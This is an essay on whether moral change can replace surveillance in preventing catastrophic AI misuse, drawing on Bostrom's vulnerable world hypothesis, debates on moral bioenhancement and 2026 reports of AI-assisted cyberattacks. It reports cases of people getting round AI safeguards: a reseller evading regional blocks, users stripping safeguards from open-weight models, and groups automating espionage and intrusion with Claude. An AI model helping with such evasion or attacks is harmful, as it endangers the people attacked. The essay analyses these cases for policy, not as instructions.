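# Can Moral Change Replace Surveillance in Preventing Catastrophic AI Misuse?

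## What the question asks

Catastrophic misuse of AI is the deliberate use of AI by a person, group or state to cause mass death or lasting damage to civilization. Suppose a company offers a model good enough at biology or breaking into computers to help one person do harm on that scale. A thousand people have accounts and enough skill to use the model that way. Of these, 999 find the idea abhorrent or have never thought of it, but one wants to do it. The company or the state can watch all thousand and try to stop that person in time. It can restrict the model's dangerous abilities to people it has vetted, and hope the vetting excludes that person. Or the society in which the thousand grew up could have taught, shamed or even medically treated its members so that this person no longer wants to do it.

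Surveillance is the systematic monitoring of people's conduct or communications to find and stop those preparing harm. Access control restricts who can obtain a dangerous capability or its ingredients, without watching the whole population. Examples include requiring a licence to buy certain chemicals and selling a model only to customers the company has checked. A moral norm is a shared rule that people follow because they think breaking it is wrong and expect others to condemn a breach. Someone who refrains from poisoning a reservoir only because police guard it is not following a moral norm, and neither is someone with a private scruple that nobody around them shares. Moral change is a lasting shift in what a population considers wrong, whether through persuasion, stigma, education or biomedical means.

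Surveillance, access control and moral norms overlap in practice. A developer that scans its customers' requests for signs of an attack is conducting surveillance, though only of its own customers, and if it closes an account because of what it finds, it is also controlling access. Norms can also help surveillance, as when someone is appalled by a colleague's plan and reports it.

The question of whether moral change can replace surveillance could mean several things. The most ambitious claim is that norms alone are enough, so that nobody who could cause a catastrophe tries to, and society is safe without monitoring anyone. In the example, the norms would have to hold for all thousand users and for anyone who opens an account next year. A more modest claim is that norms reduce how much surveillance society needs. If they cut the number of would-be attackers from ten in a thousand to one,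 or make the other users quicker to report them, the police might be able to follow tips instead of reading everybody's messages. A third possibility is that norms only delay an attack or a line of research for some years, giving engineers time to repair software and biologists time to prepare vaccines.

People can accept one of these claims and reject the others, and different evidence bears on each. One determined attacker is enough to disprove the claim that norms suffice. Whether norms reduce the need for surveillance depends on what share of people would attack and what share would report an attacker. Whether norms provide enough time depends on how long they last compared with how long the defences take to build.

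### Which kinds of catastrophe norms could prevent

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

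The default condition has three features. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something highly illegal. Second, the world has a limited capacity for global governance, and no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, actors have diverse motives. Many pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Surveillance would alter the first feature and moral change the third.

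In Bostrom's default condition, states cannot reliably prevent even acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly disfavours. The condition therefore already includes a nearly universal norm against mass killing, and advocates of moral change have to explain what further change would add.

Bostrom then sorts the dangers by who does the damage and why. In a Type-1 vulnerability, mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious individuals or small groups can cause it. His example is a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. How easy is too easy depends on how much harm one incident does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small, bulky bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if they could use that year to make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, he expects civilization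 would last only a few years.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so. Bostrom imagines a nuclear rivalry in which whichever side strikes first escapes nearly unscathed, so that fear alone could push quite ordinary leaders into war. In a Type-2b vulnerability no single actor can do much damage, but a great many gain something from a slightly harmful act, and the harm adds up, as it would if the climate were several times more sensitive to emissions than it is. (He adds a Type-0 for accidents that nobody intends, which fall outside misuse.)

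The types differ in how many people a norm has to restrain. Against a Type-2b danger, a norm can work even if a large minority ignores it. In one of Bostrom's examples, disaster comes only if half the world's population takes the harmful action, so a norm that restrained 60 per cent would avert it. Against a Type-2a danger, a norm has to restrain the leaders of a few states. They may be hard to persuade, but everyone knows who they are, and bargaining can address most of their motives. Against a Type-1 danger, a norm has to restrain everyone who has the means to cause disaster, including people whom the existing condemnation of murder does not deter, which is why Bostrom expects little from changed preferences in this case.

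On Bostrom's account, Type-1 depends on the overlap between the apocalyptic residual and the "empowered actors", the people or groups who have the means to cause a catastrophe, whatever their motives. Moral change can shrink the residual, while cheap and capable AI can enlarge the set of empowered actors, and the two effects multiply. Suppose that moral change makes people ten times less likely to want a catastrophe, while AI makes a thousand times as many people able to cause one. If the newly able are as likely as anyone else to want one, the expected number of attackers still rises a hundredfold. The answer therefore depends a good deal on how far AI has widened the set of empowered actors.

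### What AI contributes to attacks in late 2026

The evidence is best for cyberattacks. On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because it was concerned that the model would make large AI-driven attacks more likely. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic gave access for defensive work, under the name Project Glasswing, to companies including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to roughly 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. By early June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), these partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and the company was extending access to about 150 more organizations.

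A company's claim that its product is too dangerous to sell also advertises the product, so outside tests are stronger evidence. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the model succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises. No model had completed any exercise at that level before April 2025. AISI also had the model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. But the simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access, but could not say whether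 it would succeed against well-defended ones.

The research group Epoch AI then reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which distinguishes finding a weakness in software from building an exploit, a working method of taking advantage of it. Press coverage tends to merge the two skills. On an index of about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure the building of exploits, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding weaknesses was less clear. Reports of serious flaws at 21 large organizations were 262 per cent above their 2025 level in May, but Project Glasswing had also provided up to $100 million of free model use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited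 program that other AI tools had already searched.

Mythos Preview did not stay ahead for long. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 226 hard challenges built from real systems. The model solved 86 of them, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34.

The evidence on biological weapons is thinner and harder to interpret. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. These tasks are part of producing a pathogen, but doing so also requires materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, Anthropic wrote that its 2025 models had clearly fallen well short of giving a sophisticated user meaningful help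 with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer offer the same assurance about its current models. Being unable to rule out such help is weaker than finding that the models provide it, and the company described its new restrictions on biological queries as a precaution.

### Who has misused it so far

Anthropic also described the most notable abuses it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. A group that the company links to Russian state espionage used Anthropic's Claude models to automate much of a spying campaign against more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Humans stepped in mainly to adjust the workflow. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of ties to the extortion collective ShinyHunters used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A cell in northern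 Yemen had Claude write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and test-fired one rocket, apparently without success. All of these groups used models less capable than Anthropic's Mythos class.

Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that high-risk actors now differ from low-risk ones in how well they orchestrate an attack with AI, and no longer in their technical ability. This is worrying for Bostrom's overlap because it suggests that the set of empowered actors is already growing, at least for theft and espionage.

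The five biological cases are more ambiguous. All involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. One was planning experiments on how avian influenza adapts to mammals, which could help people detect a natural pandemic early or create a pandemic themselves. Anthropic's automated filters limited that researcher to its weakest models, and the company judged their help to be mostly clerical. A sweep of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

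None of the published cases is catastrophic misuse. The spies wanted secrets, the criminals wanted money, and the Yemeni cell wanted weapons. These are the common motives in Bostrom's third feature, and nobody in the cases belongs to the apocalyptic residual. The cases are therefore useful evidence of how far the means have spread, but they provide little evidence about the rare user who would want a catastrophe. They also include only what one company detected on its own service and chose to publish.

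### Hosted and open-weight models

Anthropic could see any of this only because it hosts its models. A hosted model runs on computers its developer controls, and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can scan those requests, block some, close accounts, tighten the safeguards and withdraw the model altogether. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and run it without the developer's supervision. This has benefits, including privacy, low cost and independent safety research, but release is irreversible. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that users can remove the safeguards and pass on copies, and that the developer cannot monitor or recall the model.

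Control over hosted models is also incomplete. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a reseller that was routing virologists' requests around its regional blocks. The operator was back within days, and later used other companies' more permissive models for the biology questions that Claude would have refused.

Open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by months, and estimates of the gap vary with the test:

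| Who measured | What they compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models of January to September 2025 | Cyber capability | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber capability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |

The October figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and concerns GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat the leading American models on one benchmark, CyberGym. That result means little, because Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is too close to solved to distinguish strong models, and GLM-5.3 scored below the American models on a harder test of building exploits.

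A model that is only months behind can also be much less capable. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests that the British and American governments ran on another Chinese model shortly before the planned release of its weights. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of AISI's 32-step network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It never achieved full control of a target in 41 exploit-building tasks, while the best models did so in about 20. Yet it completed the network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Attackers are already using open-source AI agents. Axios also reported that researchers had traced an automated attack on Taiwan's government to such agents.

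Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. Once someone can run such a model at home, no company sees their requests. Someone trying to make a pathogen would still have to obtain materials and equipment, which others can control, but someone planning a cyberattack would need little more than a computer.

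## The case for surveillance: a few people are enough

When anyone can obtain the means of mass killing, society can still watch people or try to change what they want. Bostrom designed the details of his "easy nukes" thought experiment to rule out each milder remedy, leaving these two options.

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". The remark annoyed him, and on a walk afterwards he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb that used it turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if glass, metal and a battery had been enough to make one.

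Szilard would try to keep the discovery secret. If he asked other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, few would listen, and if he told them why, he would be spreading the secret himself. Suppose he persuaded President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded government laboratories. Some of the expelled students and professors would guess the reason, and some of those would tell a colleague to show that they knew. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery independently. After a few cities were destroyed, governments might try to remove the ingredients, but broken glass is everywhere and no modern economy can give up metal. In Bostrom's pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can put a bomb together any more. In the version he calls optimistic, the state still turns to surveillance, but only after the first cities have been destroyed.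 It ends up raiding homes, paying informants and executing people on the spot for possessing forbidden materials.

In the story, several hundred people, acting separately, destroy civilization by each destroying a city. Bostrom finds this plausible because any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to destroy a city, out of ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, delusion, extortion or curiosity about what would happen. The first attack would also give everyone the idea. He points to hackers who have disabled city services for ransom, though he grants that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would break into a computer.

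That list includes motives found outside his apocalyptic residual, whose members would accept serious harm to themselves. An extortionist hopes to live and spend the money, so the prospect of prison may stop him. The argument for surveillance depends on the people whom the prospect of prison would not stop.

### Why threats and persuasion fall short

Deterrence works by threatening attackers with consequences that outweigh what they hope to gain. Someone who will accept any consequence can't be deterred, and Bostrom concludes that for sufficiently destructive technologies deterrence would be inadequate even if the police were certain to catch every perpetrator. The police have to stop the attack while the attacker is still preparing it. Since nobody knows in advance who the few attackers are, the police have to be able to watch everybody to see those preparations.

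Changing what people want would prevent misuse at its source, but Bostrom, who calls this preference modification, thinks it is unpromising for Type-1 dangers, such as easily made nuclear weapons. If one willing person is enough to cause a catastrophe, reducing the number of willing people doesn't prevent it unless the number reaches zero. Even if civilization would fall only after several hundred cities were destroyed, one willing person in each would be enough. He expects preference modification to offer "only very partial protection" unless someone re-engineers human nature worldwide.

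He made the same case to Chris Anderson, the head of the conference organization TED, in *How civilization could destroy itself* in April 2019. He said that anyone who tries to persuade potential attackers competes with political parties, religions and schools, which are all trying to persuade them of something else. According to the transcript on Amara, he thought deterring and persuading people was good, but that we shouldn't rely on it as "our only safeguard".

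### Counting the attackers

The argument has a simple arithmetical core:

expected attackers = empowered actors × share of them willing to attack

Bostrom considers it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred. He cites no data for this figure, so I use it only as an illustration. If all 8 billion people have the means to attack and one in a million is willing, the expected number of attackers is 8,000. A moral transformation that made people a thousand times less likely to be willing would be an extraordinary achievement, but the expected number of attackers would still be 8.

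If people decide independently, the chance of at least one attacker is 1 − e<sup>−E</sup>, where E is the expected number of attackers. With E = 8, the chance is 99.97 per cent. To bring it down to 1 per cent, the share of people willing to attack would have to fall to about one in 800 billion, 800,000 times lower than where it started.

The result is very different if few people have the means to attack. With 10,000 such people and the original one in a million willing, the expected number of attackers is 0.01, so the chance of an attack is about 1% even without moral progress. Halving the willing share would then halve the risk. The same change in a population of billions would barely reduce the risk, because so many attackers would remain.

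### Why halving the attackers barely helps

However, one attacker may not be enough to cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows how destructive the next dangerous technology will be. Given this uncertainty, Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type-1 risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent.

He gives the reasoning in words, but the algebra is short. Let n be the number of people who are both willing and able to attack, and r the number of attackers it would take to devastate civilization. Bostrom proposes treating r as roughly uniform on a logarithmic scale, so that it is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. If the possible values run from 1 up to 10<sup>k</sup>, they cover k factors of ten, and the chance that n attackers are enough is

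log<sub>10</sub>(n) / k

for any n within the range. Halving n subtracts log<sub>10</sub>(2), which is 0.301, from the top of the fraction. The risk therefore falls by 0.301/k. If the residual starts at the top of the range, where the risk is 100 per cent, halving it removes 10 per cent of the risk for k = 3 and 5 per cent for k = 6.

Bostrom's own example falls between the two. He imagines a technology that lets an average person kill at least a million people, and treats death tolls of one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion and everyone alive as about equally likely. The range from one million to 8 billion spans about 3.9 factors of ten, which gives a reduction of 7.7 per cent.

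The estimate is sensitive to where the residual starts and how wide the range is:

| Attackers it might take | Willing and able at the start | Risk at the start | Risk after halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 90% |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100% | 95% |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 10 | 33% | 23% |
| 1 to 10 | 10 | 100% | 70% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 8,000 | 100% | 100% |

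Halving the number of willing attackers does much more when the range of how many it might take is narrow. If people knew that a catastrophe would take between one and ten attackers, and ten were willing, halving that number would remove 30 per cent of the risk. Halving also removes a larger share of the risk when fewer people are willing to begin with. If ten people are willing and it might take anything up to a thousand, halving removes the same ten percentage points as in the first row, but those points are almost a third of the total risk.

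The last row is less favourable to moral change. When there are already far more attackers than a catastrophe requires, halving their number doesn't prevent it. This could well be the case on Bostrom's figures. His threshold for devastation, 15 per cent of humanity, is about 1.2 billion people. If each attacker killed a million, 1,200 attackers would be enough, so cutting their number from 8,000 to 4,000 would not prevent devastation.

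But the same algebra favours very large changes. Suppose the number of attackers needed could be anywhere from 1 to 8,000, and 8,000 people are willing. The thousandfold moral improvement leaves 8, and the chance that 8 are enough is log<sub>10</sub>(8)/3.9, or 23 per cent. That removes about three-quarters of the risk, whereas the same improvement looked useless when one attacker was sure to be enough. Bostrom's pessimism therefore depends less on the mathematics than on his judgement that nobody could cut the number of willing people by factors of ten. He says it is hard to imagine an intervention that would even greatly reduce the threat. That is a claim about how far human motives can change, so history and psychology are more relevant to it than probability theory.

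### Where changed preferences help more

Bostrom accepts that the risk is easier to reduce when few people can use a dangerous technology. The technology may at first require special equipment and training, so that for several years only scientists in a certain type of laboratory can use it. Closer screening of applicants to those laboratories could then meaningfully reduce the risk and give society time to prepare other defences. He discusses screening under preference modification, but it is a form of access control, because it keeps people who might misuse the equipment away from it without changing anyone's preferences.

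His other concession concerns Type-2a dangers, where perhaps only two superpowers or a handful of governments have the means to cause a catastrophe. He writes that the possibility of a safe nuclear first strike would be much less alarming between countries that regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do. Making a few governments more peaceable is difficult, but he thinks it is easier than converting nearly everyone in the apocalyptic residual.

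He is less hopeful about Type-2b dangers, where many small harms add up. In his example, disaster follows if half the world takes an action that saves each person who takes it a certain fraction of annual income. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt half the world. If people became altruistic enough to hold out until the saving reached 2 per cent, this would prevent disaster only where the saving happened to lie between 1 and 2 per cent.

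According to a footnote in the paper, a slightly more benevolent population might cooperate more readily and support stronger institutions, even if better motives did not stop the attackers themselves. This may be the paper's most useful concession to advocates of moral change. Moral change would then reduce risk by influencing the millions of people who were never going to attack anyone. The expected-attackers formula omits this effect, as does the estimate of 5 to 10 per cent, which Bostrom limits to first-order effects.

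### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates what sufficiently intense surveillance might look like with a system he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may remove the tag only in places with adequate sensors of their own.

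Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how a government could use such a system. He also gives the system some protections. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation requires them, and both machines and people monitor the officers for abuse. In one variant, a hundred randomly chosen citizens see an anonymized recording, and the authorities receive it only if at least ten of them think it deserves investigation.

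Such a system would also cover people who run open-weight models at home. The authorities would not need to break encryption, because the cameras would record what people typed and what appeared on their screens.

Bostrom says that if monitoring one person cost around $140 a year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of global GDP. For 8 billion people, that would be $1.12 trillion a year. At that price, he thinks the system would probably pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes. He does not say what it would have cost when he wrote, only that the prices of cameras, data transmission, storage and computing were falling.

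Bostrom argues for building a monitoring system early because a reliable one takes years to build, and governments might have only days or even hours to respond to a new threat. For example, a laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction. Governments could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom acknowledges that this amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism", and that it creates a risk even if nobody intends to turn the key. As one safeguard, he suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before the system can operate.

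He also thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, people would probably strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. A milder alternative might be to make only people on a list of suspects wear the tags.

Under the expected-attackers formula, surveillance has to meet the same standard as moral change. If 8,000 people attempt an attack and the system stops 99.9 per cent of them, 8 get through, as many as remain after the thousandfold moral improvement. For a 99 per cent chance of stopping every one, it could miss no more than about one attacker in 800,000. The formula therefore gives no reason to prefer surveillance to moral change, and Bostrom's preference has to come from a belief that surveillance can reach that reliability and persuasion cannot. He argues that a state making full use of existing technology could probably handle a considerable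 part of the Type-1 range, depending on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are and whether they look different from innocent activity.

Moral change and surveillance together would achieve far more than either alone. A thousandfold moral improvement followed by 99.9 per cent interception would leave an expected 0.008 successful attackers, and so less than a 1 per cent chance that anyone succeeds. This assumes that the remaining attackers are no better at hiding than the ones who lost interest, which may be optimistic. On these numbers, surveillance looks more like a complement to moral change than an alternative to it.

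Even a perfect national system would leave a gap if one country declined to join. Bostrom says that if a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for any state to go without the necessary monitoring and control, even if it refused because its constitution protects privacy. He therefore pairs preventive policing with a global authority strong enough to make every state comply.

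### What the argument does and does not recommend

Readers have often taken all this as a proposal. In April 2019 the Oxford student newspaper *Cherwell* reported on the TED conversation under the headline "Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor". Bostrom told the newspaper that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He said it observes that the present world order has two features that leave it vulnerable, and that a general ability to protect civilization would require both extremely effective policing, supported by mass surveillance, and a way to solve the worst coordination problems between states.

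This is a fair account of the text. Bostrom says that he has almost nothing to say about the possible downsides of surveillance and global governance, that this does not mean they are minor, and that he offers no judgement on the overall balance. He does mention some downsides, including that despots could become harder to overthrow and that people could grow afraid to say anything unconventional. But the paper is less neutral than the remark to Cherwell suggests. Bostrom claims to have found a real reason for much stronger surveillance, and the reason carries more weight the more probable the vulnerable world hypothesis is.

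For the near term, he recommends much milder steps. He would track dangerous materials, check the customers of biotechnology suppliers, vet laboratory staff and improve protection for whistleblowers. He would also maintain the global taboo on biological weapons, which is a moral norm, so he thinks at least one norm is worth defending now, though he objects to norms as a general solution.

Four years later he put more weight on the dangers of surveillance. In a November 2023 interview with UnHerd, Bostrom said that governments could already collect huge amounts of data but had lacked the analysts to make much use of it. AI could estimate every citizen's political opinions at once and write each of them a separate message to manipulate them. A sufficiently powerful regime might make itself impossible to overthrow. He said a global surveillance dystopia could itself count as an existential catastrophe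 if it were bad enough and permanent.

### Whether the premises hold

The case for surveillance holds only if a technology like easy nukes is likely to appear. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calls the opposing view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make its own extinction nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are now. He writes that he implicitly believed this for most of his life but has come to doubt it.

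No ordinary experiment can decide between the two hypotheses, because they concern every technology anyone might invent. Somebody could refute the friendly view by building a cheap device that ends civilization, but the answer would come too late to help. Nielsen thinks people fall back on intuitions from their own professions. Physicists and chemists have repeatedly seen simple rules produce shocking results, while economists mostly have not.

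In the TED conversation, Anderson objected more specifically that if nuclear explosions were easy to set off, they would have happened naturally long ago, and Earth would never have been stable enough for life. Bostrom replied, in the transcript on Amara, that some things, such as stacking ten blocks, are easy to do on purpose but never happen by chance. Nielsen adds that random processes go through the possible arrangements of matter extremely slowly, while someone who understands the physics can search in the right place.

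Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one and would think a planetary fire absurd. Then their chemists learn to make a little oxygen and an intense spark. The magnesium burns hot enough to split the carbon dioxide and release more oxygen, and the fire spreads across the sands. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry. The example counters the claim that a long history without disaster proves a world safe, but it is not evidence that Earth has a similar hidden danger.

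A better objection is that a technology's danger also depends on what else exists. As Nielsen points out, fire is much less of a threat to a city with fire-resistant materials, fire engines and building rules, and whether a virus causes a pandemic depends partly on the immunity people already have. Cheap vaccines, good masks or quickly repaired software might therefore prevent the catastrophes that the argument relies on surveillance to prevent. One could reply that a technology these defences can handle was never a black ball. That reply saves the hypothesis by definition but makes it less informative, because nobody looking at a new technology can tell whether defences will catch up. Bostrom wants protective technologies to come before the dangerous ones, and he says that a vulnerability can close. But he worries about cases where attack keeps its advantage permanently, and faster work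 on defences would not be enough for those.

The formula can be challenged because it treats willingness and ability as unrelated. People who want destruction for its own sake may be worse than average at organizing, in which case the willing share is lower among empowered actors than in the whole population. Groups with political aims may be more competent, but governments can sometimes bargain with them. Bostrom would point to Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, organized groups that sought nuclear and biological weapons and, he thinks, would probably have used them. Capable AI also weakens the objection, since it can supply some of the competence that a would-be attacker lacks.

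Finally, a government able to prevent a catastrophe may not use its power to do so. States with ample authority still subsidize pollution and protect favoured industries, and officials who could watch everyone would have strong reasons to watch their opponents. Nielsen calls Bostrom's remedy extreme and suspects that there are other ways out, but he does not commit to one. He also asks whether anyone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", a system with very strong guarantees that it would suppress catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free as they are now. He is somewhat encouraged by how badly governments have designed existing systems, because he sees many obvious improvements that nobody has tried. Most systems have little outside oversight and no effective competition, and they rarely divide the work among parties with different motives.

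## The case for moral change

Bostrom dismissed changing people's preferences as a defence against Type-1 dangers, unless someone could re-engineer human nature worldwide. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu had already proposed attempting this in 2008, through moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs, genetic changes or brain interventions to strengthen people's altruism and sense of justice. Later writers have been less ambitious. Some would treat only volunteers and hope that the effect spreads. Others would try to influence everyone whose help a would-be attacker needs, rather than change the attacker's mind.

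### Changing human nature

Persson and Savulescu summarized their case in five claims, which Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes and then attacks one by one:

1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. As science advances, small groups and even single individuals become able to harm millions of people.
3. Even if only a tiny fraction of humanity is immoral enough to want this, a population of billions is bound to include some such people, unless humanity is extensively morally enhanced.
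4. Moral enhancement on that scale is not possible now and probably will not be soon.
5. Scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse until effective moral enhancement exists, and making people cleverer would increase the danger by speeding progress up.

The second and third claims anticipate Bostrom's overlap between means and motive by eleven years. The first claim is more contentious. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), Persson and Savulescu point out that most drivers could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, while few will ever have the chance to save as many. To save lives, you have to be present when a threat arises and able to stop it. They also compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if you remove one card.

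Harris calls the first claim "manifestly absurd" and gives two counterexamples. In December 2009 a passenger named Jasper Schuringa overpowered a man who was trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board. Vaccination ended smallpox, which killed at least 300 million people in the twentieth century. Persson and Savulescu reply that eradicating smallpox took ten years and required work in every country, while starting an epidemic would take far less time and knowledge. Harris's examples show that rescuers can sometimes save as many people as attackers could kill, especially once a vaccine exists. But that depends on the technology and on how well people have prepared, so the first claim is more convincing as a warning about particular weapons than as a general law.

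Persson and Savulescu want biomedical treatment as well as education because they think people often know what is right and fail to do it. They argue that human moral psychology evolved in small groups with simple tools, so people sympathize with relatives and neighbours, care little about strangers, and feel hardly more for a hundred victims than for one. Education can correct false beliefs, but it may not supply the missing motivation. They cite similarities between identical twins, and research suggesting that women are on average more altruistic than men, as evidence that altruism and the sense of justice have a biological basis. They suggest making men in general more like those men who resemble women in empathy and aggression.

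In 2008, Persson and Savulescu concluded that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory, like education or fluoride in the water, because the people who should take it are "least likely to be inclined to use" it. Gibson (2020), in *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, reports that they still defended this view in 2013 but have since moved away from it. In *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced* (2017), Persson and Savulescu describe their proposal as cautious. They admit that people could misuse moral bioenhancement, that it would not be enough without education and legal reform, and that researchers may never find a safe method. But they still do not rule out imposing it without consent, particularly on children, in whom they expect it to work best. They add that parents already coerce children a great deal for their own good.

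Harris finds a gap in the plan even if everyone takes the treatment. Persson and Savulescu say that a very few malevolent people are enough to put everyone at unacceptable risk, but they expect enhancement only to reduce malevolence. By their own standard, the risk remains unacceptable if even a few attackers are left. The expected-attackers formula implies the same when one attacker is enough to cause a catastrophe. Persson and Savulescu answer a related objection, that incompetent people are dangerous too, by saying they consider moral enhancement necessary for safety and never called it sufficient. That position is reasonable, but it means that even their compulsory programme would need surveillance alongside it.

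### What the treatments do so far

The best-known candidate is oxytocin, a hormone that promotes trust, sympathy and bonding between parents and children. Researchers can raise its level with a nasal spray. The extra sympathy seems to go mainly to the recipient's own group. In experiments that Persson and Savulescu describe, people who had taken oxytocin were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several others if that person was of a different race. Oxytocin would therefore be a poor treatment for someone who hates another group enough to consider attacking it.

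Electrical and magnetic stimulation of the brain has a similar problem. According to the review *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, stimulation is likely to enhance only specific capacities that contribute to moral behaviour, and the behaviour does not always change in the desired direction. For example, more empathy may lead people to treat their own group better and retaliate more harshly against other groups.

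In *Moral Enhancement Won't Work*, Andersson quotes Persson and Savulescu's admission in their 2012 book that biomedical methods with sufficiently precise effects had not been found, "and perhaps they never will be." Even a method that made people more generous in a laboratory might have no effect on the rare person who wants to kill millions. Testing its effect on such people would be extremely hard, because researchers would have to identify them and then wait to see what they did.

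More altruism could also make some attackers more dangerous. Torres (2017), in *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks*, argues that enhancement could reduce the threat from some malicious agents while appreciably increasing it from others. Someone who believes that human extinction would spare animals and future generations a great deal of suffering might become more determined to cause it if their compassion grew stronger. Torres concludes that enhancement should be either compulsory or unavailable to the public.

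### Freedom, and whose morality

Harris also objects to moral bioenhancement on principle. He quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thinks that doing good has moral value only if a person could have done otherwise, so a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would remove virtue too. He would rather rely on upbringing, education and generally improving people's ability to think, which he considers the only proven methods.

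Persson and Savulescu reply that enhancement doesn't threaten freedom on either of the two main views of free will. If people can be free even when earlier causes fully determine their choices, enhancement will just cause them to do what they judge right more often, as very good people already do. If people are free because nothing fully determines their choices, then a drug can't fully determine them either. This second possibility is a problem for catastrophe prevention, because people who can act against the treatment's influence can still choose to attack.

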